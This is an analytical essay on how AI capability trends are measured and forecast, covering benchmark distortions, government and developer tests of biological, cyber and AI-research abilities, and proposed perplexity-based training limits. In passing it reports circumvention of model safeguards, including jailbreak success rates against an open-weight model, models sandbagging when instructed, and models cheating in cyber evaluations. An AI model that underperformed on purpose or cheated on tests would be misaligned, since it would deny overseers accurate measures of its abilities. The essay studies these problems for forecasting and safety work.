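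Leading models passed through the easy range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. The horizon doubled about every six months during that period and about every three months afterwards. If capability had grown steadily, the horizon should have risen faster in the first period than in the second, so this distortion probably hid some of the acceleration rather than creating it.

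That is good evidence of a real speed-up on METR's tasks, but not of a general one. Nguyen and Fithian estimate difficulty from the models' own results, so training on particular kinds of task would affect their scale too. They also assume that the relationship between human time and difficulty is the same for every model. If developers had trained the newer models especially heavily on the longer kinds of task, the analysis would count the resulting gains as higher ability.

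Data from inside AI companies give some reason to doubt that progress has been as fast outside benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used ECI scores to predict METR horizons for recent models, then compared them with task lengths that OpenAI and Google had reported from their own work. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly than predicted.

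The size of the gap doesn't by itself affect the trend. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, so the horizon on real work could stay 33 times shorter than METR's while growing at the same rate. The slower growth is more relevant, but the data cover only a few months. Employees may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured horizon. Naam's predictions extend METR's scale into a range where METR's own measurements are unreliable.

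The acceleration on mathematics and programming is fairly well supported. Checking whether it extends to other subjects would require a fixed set of other tests with results from well before and well after reasoning models arrived. Few benchmarks cover such a wide range of ability, which Epoch AI describes as the main limitation of its study.

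## How dangerous capabilities are tested and reported

Leading AI developers test new models for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as by developing a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. They publish the results in system cards. A high score on one of these tests may require the developer to add stronger safeguards, whereas a high coding score helps sell the model. Developers' attention to dangerous-capability tests can therefore lower scores as well as raise them.

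Governments also test models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 leading models by the end of 2025, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work in the United States.

| | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattack | Automated AI research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main tests | Questions about laboratory work, written procedures, studies of novices | Short hacking tasks, attacks on simulated networks | Software and machine-learning tasks, simplified research projects |
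| Who runs them | Developers, AISI | Developers, AISI, CAISI | Developers, AISI, METR |
| Commercial reason to improve the skill | Strong for ordinary research, little for weapons | Strong, through coding and cyber defence | Very strong, since coding agents are a product |
| Why scores may be too low | Refusals, filtered training data, weak elicitation | Limits on computing, simple scaffolds | Simple scaffolds, too few long tasks |
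| Why scores may be too high | Practice with similar questions | Cheating, undefended targets | Heavy training on similar tasks |

### Biology and chemistry

In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the best models beat PhD-level experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. AISI used two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. The experts scored 38% on biology and 48% on chemistry. Models passed the experts on biology in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored roughly 61%, about 1.6 times the experts' score.

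AISI also studied whether models help people without scientific training. Those who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure of those who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have. This kind of study is closer to the real risk than a question set because it measures what a person can do with the model's help.

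Developers have good commercial reasons to improve most of these skills. Biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A model that gets better at planning ordinary experiments will probably also do better on misuse tests, since much of the knowledge is the same. But few customers want help with the steps specific to weapons, and developers try to block such help.

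Developers can limit dangerous answers by training a model to refuse or by adding a second model that monitors conversations. Both safeguards can lower a test score without lowering the underlying ability. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a test's questions correctly but refuses half of them at random, so it scores 30%. Its successor can answer 75% but refuses 70% at random, so it scores 22.5%. A trend line through the two scores would slope downwards even though the ability had grown.

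Safeguards against biological misuse got much stronger in some models. When AISI compared two models released six months apart, an expert needed ten minutes to find a general way around the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours for the second's. Once past the safeguards, AISI typically got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with none. The safeguards had not removed the ability, so testing a released model with them in place would have measured mainly its willingness to help.

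Filtering harmful material out of the training data may prevent a model from ever learning a dangerous skill. AISI assessed this method on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found it effective and selective, but noted that it might not withstand fine-tuning. A low score may therefore accurately reflect what a filtered model can do today but be a poor guide to what someone could train it to do.

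Weak elicitation can also keep scores low. AISI saw considerable progress on multi-step biological design when models had web search and specialist software, so a plain question-and-answer test may understate what models can do.

### Released models and modified ones

Which version of a model to test depends on who might misuse it and how. If the concern is misuse of a closed model by a member of the public, the evaluator should test the released version and try to get past its safeguards. For a model with open weights, the evaluator also has to consider what a capable group could do by training it further. AISI notes that users of such models can cheaply remove trained refusals and switch off monitoring, and that the developer can't later repair users' copies.

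Some open-weight models hardly need modifying. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic published this study and competes with Zhipu, but an outside group, the non-profit SaferAI, got a similar result with the previous version, GLM-5.2. That model refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

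If a closed model refuses test questions that an open model answers, comparing their scores will make the closed model look weaker than it is and the open model look closer to the frontier. Testing released models in some years and versions without safeguards in others distorts a trend in the same way.

A model could also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models can do this when told to, but in its tests up to late 2025 it saw no sandbagging without such instructions. Its detection methods were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task. If models started sandbagging without instructions, their scores would be too low by an unknown amount.

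### Cyberattack

AISI estimates how long each of its hacking tasks would take a human expert, then calculates a time horizon, as METR does for software. In late 2025 it estimated that this time horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months, or growth of about 5.9 times a year, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

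The two estimates cover different periods. AISI's slower trend starts in early 2023, while the faster one starts in late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Other measurements also suggest fast recent growth. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI used METR's data to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks since late 2024.

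AISI's estimate depends heavily on a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a short piece of text, and the limit covers everything the model reads and writes). Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Only six tasks last eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them on every attempt even with the limit, so the estimates for the newest models are very uncertain.

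The limit makes the trend too flat as well as too low, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated networks, 40 times the limit, and thinks performance would keep improving beyond that. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026, found that each doubling of the computing budget added about the same amount of progress through the networks, with no plateau.

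A better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools, also raises scores. AISI's 2025 trends report describes an experiment in which two weeks of work on a scaffold raised one model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an ordinary one needed. AISI uses the same simple scaffold and token limit for all its horizon estimates, so they are comparable but understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

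Other features of the tests could make the danger look greater than it is. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and runs begin after the attacker has got in. In July 2026, AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Undetected cheating raises scores, and would make the trend too steep if newer models cheated more often or more successfully.

Developers have a clear reason to improve cyber skills, because people who repair software also need to find its flaws. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Practice at ordinary coding probably improves these skills too. The similar doubling times for cyber and software tasks fit that explanation but don't prove it.

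Developers may also have changed how much they train models for hacking. The forum post on METR's test suggested that Anthropic held back on this training in early 2025. If a developer held back and later began to train the skill, its hacking score would jump faster than general capability. This could have contributed to the recent jumps, but nobody outside the companies has the training records to check.

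### Automated AI research

Tests of models' ability to do AI research overlap heavily with the coding work that developers already train models to do and sell as a service. AISI's tests include software tasks and simplified AI research projects. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, they completed more than 40%.

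That is a rise of at least 2.5 in log-odds in under two years, and much of it may be specific to the domain. A model that writes and debugs code well can do part of a researcher's job, but its ability to do the rest may not have improved at the same rate. When models designed AI evaluations for METR, the evaluations were useless, which is a reason to doubt that it has.

Under-elicitation in tests of dangerous capabilities can make progress look too fast if it lowers early scores more than later ones. AISI compared agents on SWE-bench using a simple scaffold and the best one available from outside developers. The better scaffold raised the success rate by almost 40% in late 2024, but the difference has since shrunk. Suppose the simple agent scored 20% and the better one 28% in the first year, and both scored 60% later. The simple agent's log-odds of success would have risen by 1.8 and the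 better one's by 1.35, so a trend based on the simple scaffold would be about a third too steep.

AISI doesn't know why the difference shrank. Newer models may need less help from scaffolds, the benchmark may be close to saturation, or scaffold builders may not have adapted their designs to the latest models yet. If they do, results from the simple scaffold will again understate what the best agents can do.

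Developers can also test a model's research ability on their own work. These tests are more realistic than a public benchmark but harder for outsiders to check, as METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic shows.

### Missing details in system cards

A reader can correct for weak elicitation only if the evaluator describes the elicitation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared the chemical and biological tests in three system cards from spring 2025 with STREAM, a reporting standard developed with experts from government, industry and universities. The cards covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

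The researchers judged each test against up to 23 criteria, such as whether the developer reported the number of questions, the scoring method and the performance of human experts. At least one card fully met eight criteria for at least one test, and partly met another eight. No card met the remaining seven. None fully described elicitation, gave an example question, or specified results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

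Individual tests were documented less fully than this combined score suggests. The best-documented test in the Gemini card at least partly met five of 19 applicable criteria. The best-documented one in the Claude card met 11 of 23, and one in the o3 card met 11 of 20.

The format of a test can hide progress. OpenAI ran the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, in a version with one correct option per question, and both o1 and o3 scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later used its recommended format, in which a model has to identify every correct option. o1 then scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, a rise of 0.38 in log-odds that a forecaster with only OpenAI's figures would have missed. The easier version may have reached its ceiling at 59%.

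The Gemini model card left out expert scores. Researchers who added them found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had faced a harder format on one test. Leaving out a human comparison makes it hard to judge which scores are worrying, though it doesn't change the slope of a trend.

If a developer doesn't report how it elicited a model's capabilities, readers can't tell whether the capability trend is biased or in which direction. The trend is too steep if the developer tests each new model more thoroughly than the last, and too shallow if it tests less thoroughly as testing gets more expensive.

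Three cards are a small sample, and the researchers chose them because they were unusually detailed. The developers also wrote them before the standard existed, and some developers may have withheld details to avoid helping attackers. The researchers suggest showing those details to an independent third party, who could publicly confirm that the elicitation was good.

### Old models in academic papers

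Academic studies more often err by testing models that are far from the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law, coding, education and science. For 12,668 of these papers, the ECI could be used to compare the tested models with the best one available at the time.

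The median gap was 10.45 ECI points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Some researchers tested old models, and others tested a cheaper version when a stronger one from the same family was available. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the gap grows by 4.07 points a year.

The gap between the best models and those in published papers is growing, so a trend line through the published results is too low and rises too slowly. The best models gained about 18 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If the models in published papers fell another four points behind each year, the trend line would rise by only 14 points a year, which is 23% too slow.

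The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave a test date, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the rest. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was just 3.52 points. The estimated dates may have inflated the overall figure, or researchers who report dates may be more careful to use recent models.

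Test settings add to the problem. Only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models reported whether the reasoning feature was on. Small performance losses from different settings can also compound. In Gringras and Salahshoor's illustration, nine settings that each retain 95% of a model's performance would together retain only 63%. This assumes the losses are independent, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

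They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. Someone reviewing the literature on AI in biology could therefore read that "AI" can't do a task when the researchers had tested only a small, old model without tools. The study doesn't show that stronger models would have succeeded, because nobody repeated the experiments with them.

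### The open-weight gap in cybersecurity

Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity than on general benchmarks. This is the pattern to expect if developers train harder for popular benchmarks than for cyber tests, and open-weight developers do so most. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that open-weight developers optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, so general scores could understate how far behind their models are.

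*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis to measure the general gap between open-weight and closed models. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. For cybersecurity, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) uses Epoch AI's cyber version of the ECI and reports that GLM-5.3 matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's first cyber index, built to assess Mythos Preview, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack.

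Measuring the gap in months avoids one difficulty with comparing indices, since stretching either scale would leave the dates unchanged. But the two figures use different tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, after the cyber estimate. The gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind at release, and the gap grew to 93 days because 29 days passed without a better open-weight model.

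The gap also varies a lot between models. By Raschka's method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. Ergo's gap of almost six months is close to the cyber figure, but it comes from a general index.

AISI's tests allow comparisons at closer dates. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks and from just under seven months earlier on simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives gaps in general capability for similar periods.

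| Period | General gap | Cyber gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | About 3 months (Epoch AI, October) | 6 to 10 months (AISI, models from January to September) |
| First half of 2026 | 4 months (Epoch AI, May) | 4 to 7 months (AISI, July) |
| Late 2026 | 3 months (Raschka, December) | 6 to 7 months (Barry, October) |

The cyber gap is at least as large as the general gap in every row, which makes a fluke less likely. In the middle row, though, the lower end of the cyber range equals the general gap. That lower end comes from the short hacking tasks, which AISI considers stronger evidence than its few simulated networks. AISI also made no special effort to get the open-weight models to perform their best, so its cyber gaps may be slightly too large.

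Even if the difference is real, it may not be caused by open-weight developers training on benchmarks. Closed developers may have put more effort into cybersecurity, or their models may be better at keeping track of a long task. The cause matters for forecasts. If open-weight developers have inflated their general scores, the general gap is misleading and the cyber gap is more accurate. If closed developers have worked especially hard on cybersecurity, both gaps may be accurate for their own domain.

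A test that neither group had much reason to train for could help separate these explanations. One possible example is Epoch AI's benchmark on assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, on which open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months in September 2026. Closed developers' special effort on cybersecurity can't explain that gap, but weaker vision in open-weight models might. A firmer answer would require testing the same open and closed models on the same day, using popular benchmarks, cyber tests and several unfamiliar but harmless tasks.

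## Forecasting when dangerous-capability thresholds will be crossed

Safeguards take time to build, so AI developers try to estimate in advance when their models will reach a dangerous-capability threshold. OpenAI does this under its Preparedness Framework, which sorts abilities such as acting autonomously into levels of risk. In 2024, OpenAI wrote that it develops measures to "track, evaluate, and forecast" autonomy, and that the ability to complete software tasks was a key part of its Medium risk level. SWE-bench was one of several tests it used for this. When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in 2026, it still described tracking and forecasting coding ability as an important part of the framework.

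Neither post predicts a date or explains how a forecast would change a decision. But the choice of benchmark could have mattered a great deal. Anyone using SWE-bench Verified as a warning sign of autonomy in early 2026 would have seen progress slow, and faulty tasks could explain most of that slowdown.

Forecasters can also start from a general measure of capability. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods for predicting AI agents' benchmark scores. One-step methods predict the score directly from a model's release date or training compute. Two-step methods first predict a general measure, such as the main factor behind scores on many benchmarks, and then use it to predict the score on the target benchmark. The researchers backtested the methods by using earlier results to predict later ones that were already known.

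A two-step forecast depends less on how much developers have focused on the target benchmark. But it assumes that a given level of general capability will always produce about the same score on that benchmark. If developers start training models for hacking, hacking scores will rise faster than general capability, and the forecast date will be too late. Backtesting would reveal this weakness only if developers had made a similar change during the period tested.

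### How forecasts have turned out

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions. AI researchers underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

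Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed a separate survey and found much smaller errors. The table compares some of the forecasts from both sources with the results.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, Todd's forecast | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd's forecast | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
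| METR's 80% time horizon, typical forecast on Todd's panel | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| FrontierMath, survey median | 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, survey median | 60% by the end of 2025 | 72.6% |

The survey median was also about right on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research tasks, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Developers may have started putting more effort into models' hacking skills, or the forecasters may have misjudged the test.

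Todd's forecast of 32% on FrontierMath was higher than most but still 62 points too low. Some of that miss may come from changes to the test. Errors capped scores on the first version's three lower tiers at 57%, so a score of 94% on those tiers must come from corrected questions. Models had scored 40% at the end of 2025. If the corrections came after that, and models had failed every faulty question, they had solved about 70% of the sound questions. The rise to 94% would then be 1.9 in log-odds instead of 3.2. The same adjustment would raise Todd's forecast to 56%, which is still much too low.

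Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old rate and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that when scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Progress can be faster than forecast even if lab attention has inflated the trend used to make the forecast. The forecast date will be too late if general capability starts improving faster, if lab attention grows faster than before, or if developers start working on tests they used to ignore. FrontierMath was a prominent test, and OpenAI had commissioned part of it, so attention may have contributed a lot to a high score on it.

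Results outside benchmarks are more informative. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, cited by Todd, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Practising benchmark questions can't explain these results, but both come from domains in which developers invested heavily, so they are weak evidence of how quickly models will improve at, for example, designing biological weapons.

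Ho and colleagues also tested their own method, which extends the trend in the capability scale behind the ECI. They deliberately chose the worst possible starting date, September 2024. A forecast made then would have "slightly underestimated" progress over the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived. But they later estimated that capabilities grew by 0.35 units a year before the speed-up and 0.69 after it, so a forecaster who kept using the old rate would have been about six months behind after one year.

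The method has done well since. Ho and colleagues' formula for converting capability into time horizons gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of about three hours. Adding six months of growth at their main estimate of 0.55 units a year gives just over eight hours for February 2026. That is within METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, but the interval is so wide that many other forecasts would also fall within it.

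A single speed-up could have caused most of the misses that Todd describes, so they are not independent and count for less than their number suggests as evidence that the next forecasts will also be too slow. One forecast was slightly too fast. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as in AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress.

### Four doublings from a threshold

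Ho and colleagues estimate that a model's time horizon doubles about every five months, although a footnote in their paper implies about four. If a model will cross a threshold after four more doublings, it will do so in 20 months at the five-month rate.

Now imagine that a quarter of the slope came from rising attention, which levels off today. The horizon had been growing by 0.20 doublings a month, and it now grows by 0.15. Each doubling takes 6.7 months, so the wait is about 27 months. For n doublings that used to take d months each, with a share f of the slope from attention:

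wait = n × d / (1 − f)

The quarter is only an illustration, because nobody has measured this share for a dangerous capability. Estimates of how much of the rise on SWE-bench Pro was specific to that benchmark range from roughly a third to roughly four-fifths. With a share of a third, the wait would be 30 months, and with four-fifths, it would be 100 months.

When attention levels off, the models keep what they have already gained from it. If attention had added 0.05 doublings a month for two years, the gain would be 1.2 doublings, or eight months of progress at the slower rate. A comment on the forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* similarly argues that if the speed-up from the rapid growth of reinforcement learning ended soon, it would move the long-term trend forward once, by less than a year.

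In a domain that developers have neglected, the trend instead predicts too late a crossing. Such a domain might also be four doublings from its threshold but improve only through general capability, at 6.7 months per doubling. The trend then predicts a crossing in 27 months. If a developer starts training for the domain and adds 0.8 in log-odds, as in the earlier examples, the horizon gains 1.14 doublings. The remaining 2.86 doublings take 19 months.

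| Domain | What happens next | Forecast from past trend | Actual wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Already targeted | Attention keeps rising at the same rate | 20 months | 20 months |
| Already targeted | Attention levels off | 20 months | 27 months |
| Neglected | Developers continue to neglect it | 27 months | 27 months |
| Neglected | New training adds 1.14 doublings | 27 months | 19 months |

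The new training could come at any time in the first 19 months without changing the date in the last row. If it comes later, there may be almost no warning. After 20 months of neglect, for example, the model is one doubling short of the threshold, which would take almost seven months at the trend rate, but a new model with the extra 1.14 doublings would cross it on release. A developer should therefore also ask whether one round of targeted training could close the remaining gap.

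### Correcting the forecast

Sealed tests, whose questions developers can't see, are the most familiar correction. OpenAI recommends privately written tests and gives the example of GDPval, in which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers. Keeping tests private should prevent models from copying or remembering solutions. If a developer owns the test, someone also has to keep the questions from the people who train its models. For a dangerous capability, it would be safer for an outside body to hold the questions.

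Sealed tests don't remove domain gain, but forecasts should still include it, because a model's hacking skill helps someone planning a cyberattack however the model acquired it. In the example of the levelling trend, a sealed test would correctly show that the model had reached its current horizon, but not whether the attention behind that progress was about to stop.

Fixed elicitation budgets, which give every model the same tools, number of attempts and computing limit, prevent growing test budgets from being mistaken for progress. But if the setup is weak, they can hide how close a model is to a threshold. OpenAI reported in a 2024 post that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite, an easier version of SWE-bench, with an early scaffold and 28.3% with the best one. The difference is 2.65 in log-odds. At the slope used earlier for time horizons (0.7 per doubling), that would be 3.8 doublings,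 nearly the whole distance in the example. However, the early scaffold was unusually poor, and the slope may not suit this test.

Evaluators could test each model twice, once with a fixed budget to measure how fast capabilities are improving, and once with the strongest setup available to measure how far the model is from the threshold. They would have to repeat the second test as tools improve, because better tools can push a released model over a threshold without further training. OpenAI says this is why its framework calls for testing before, during and after training.

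A third correction is to compare the trend with one from a test that developers have not targeted, such as WeirdML, the programming test on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. If the horizon doubles every five months on the targeted test and every 6.7 months on the untargeted one, rising attention from developers could account for a quarter of the targeted slope, and a reasonable forecast is 20 to 27 months. The two tests must have comparable units, and scores on both must depend on the same general capability. Once forecasters rely on the untargeted test, developers will have a reason to work on it, so it may not stay untargeted.

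The most direct way to deal with the problem is to make forecasts conditional on developers' effort. A forecaster would give one date if spending on cyber training keeps growing, another if it levels off, and a third if developers start a major new programme. Outsiders don't know which of these is happening. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a developer allocates its computing power, how much of its AI research AI performs, and how well people oversee its agents. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. Publishing these measurements would help forecasters a little, and the allocation of computing power would be most useful to them if it separated training for coding, cybersecurity and biology.

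Conditional forecasts are also hard to evaluate. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. If spending levels off, nobody will find out when the threshold would have been crossed under faster spending. A forecast conditional on higher cyber-training spending may also overstate the training's effect, because a developer that spends more on it may have a larger general budget that drives some of the progress.

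### A limit based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that depends less on benchmarks. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave the actual first token, p₂ the probability it gave the second, and so on. A lower log-perplexity means better predictions. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 50%, its log-perplexity is 0.69. Developers usually measure this after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, and also call it pretraining loss.

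Pachocki expects models to gain major new abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know which ones. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a proposal for developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone.

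OpenAI also published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own private code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A further fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate, but less than eight months at the new one. Training for benchmark formats is unlikely to explain this change, so the change is some evidence that underlying progress has sped up. But because the test set is all code, putting more or better code into pretraining would also lower log-perplexity.

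The measurements could also be inaccurate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI used a small amount of text and that the figures may not account for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but doubts that it is.

Differences in tokens are a bigger problem when comparing companies. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the logarithms in the formula add up to −800 for both. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.67, and a limit of 0.70 would stop only the second model. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make them look closer to any limit. Dividing by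 the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this if everyone used the same text.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, the first being that it does not capture progress from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

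If a point on Anthropic's index is about as large as one on the ECI, the gap between GPT-4o and o1 is roughly three doublings of the time horizon. A forecaster tracking only loss would have missed most of the distance in the four-doublings example. Mowshowitz similarly argues that pretraining at OpenAI hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress in between must have come from elsewhere.

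Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. A developer could change its training, at almost no cost, so that loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that could never output the letter Z might be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but Larsen and colleagues worry more about subtle changes, such as a new training objective, where it may be unclear whether the developer is gaming the measure.

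Developers normally want high benchmark scores, but under a limit they would benefit from looking less capable. Any measure that triggers restrictions creates this incentive. Kaplan prefers broader measures and suggests also tracking the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A developer could lower those scores too, by weakening elicitation or training its model to refuse.

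The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments, and there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues think further training may already be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They also warn that developers would keep discovering better methods without using them, so progress could jump if a company broke the limit or thieves stole the methods.

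Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable third party enforces it, because it would gain time and developers could improve the rules later. Their position seems right if the limit is used alongside other measures. Perplexity can show that pretraining is speeding up, but forecasters can't use it to predict when a model will cross a particular threshold without evidence linking a level of perplexity to a capability such as breaking into a defended network.

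### Warning too early or too late

A warning that comes too early makes a developer pay for safeguards before it needs them. Those safeguards may slow useful products or block legitimate biologists, and people may take the next warning less seriously. If the warning comes too late, people can misuse a model before adequate safeguards exist. The developer can't undo the release of an open-weight model.

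How early to prepare depends on how much worse it is to be late than early. Suppose each month of being late causes k times as much loss as each month of being early. The expected loss is lowest if the developer is ready on the date when the chance that a model has already crossed the threshold reaches 1/(1 + k). If being late is nine times as bad, that chance is 10%.

In the example, a forecaster might put a 50% chance on attention levelling off (27 months), 30% on its continuing to rise (20 months) and 20% on its levelling off before a new push adds 1.14 doublings (19 months). With k = 9, the developer should be ready in 19 months, even though 27 months is the most likely wait. If the forecaster ruled out a new push and moved its 20% to levelling off, the deadline would move only to 20 months. Correcting an inflated trend can therefore add seven months to the most likely date while barely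 changing when safeguards need to be ready. The correction would matter much more if being early and being late were about equally bad, or if the forecaster were nearly certain that attention had stopped rising.

A developer can also wait for signs that progress is speeding up. Ho and colleagues tested an alarm on simulated data. It fits two straight lines to the capability of the best models over time and goes off if the second is at least twice as steep as the first. When noise was moderate and every model sped up, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But it also went off in 38% of simulations with no speed-up, and this rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. On the real data, it detected a 1.95-fold speed-up in 2024, just below the threshold.

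If the pace really doubled in 20 out of 100 periods and the alarm caught every case, it would also go off falsely in about 30 of the other 80, so only 40% of alarms would be real. An alarm that unreliable would not justify delaying a release, but it would justify more testing, including checking whether the speed-up also appears on tests that developers have not worked on.
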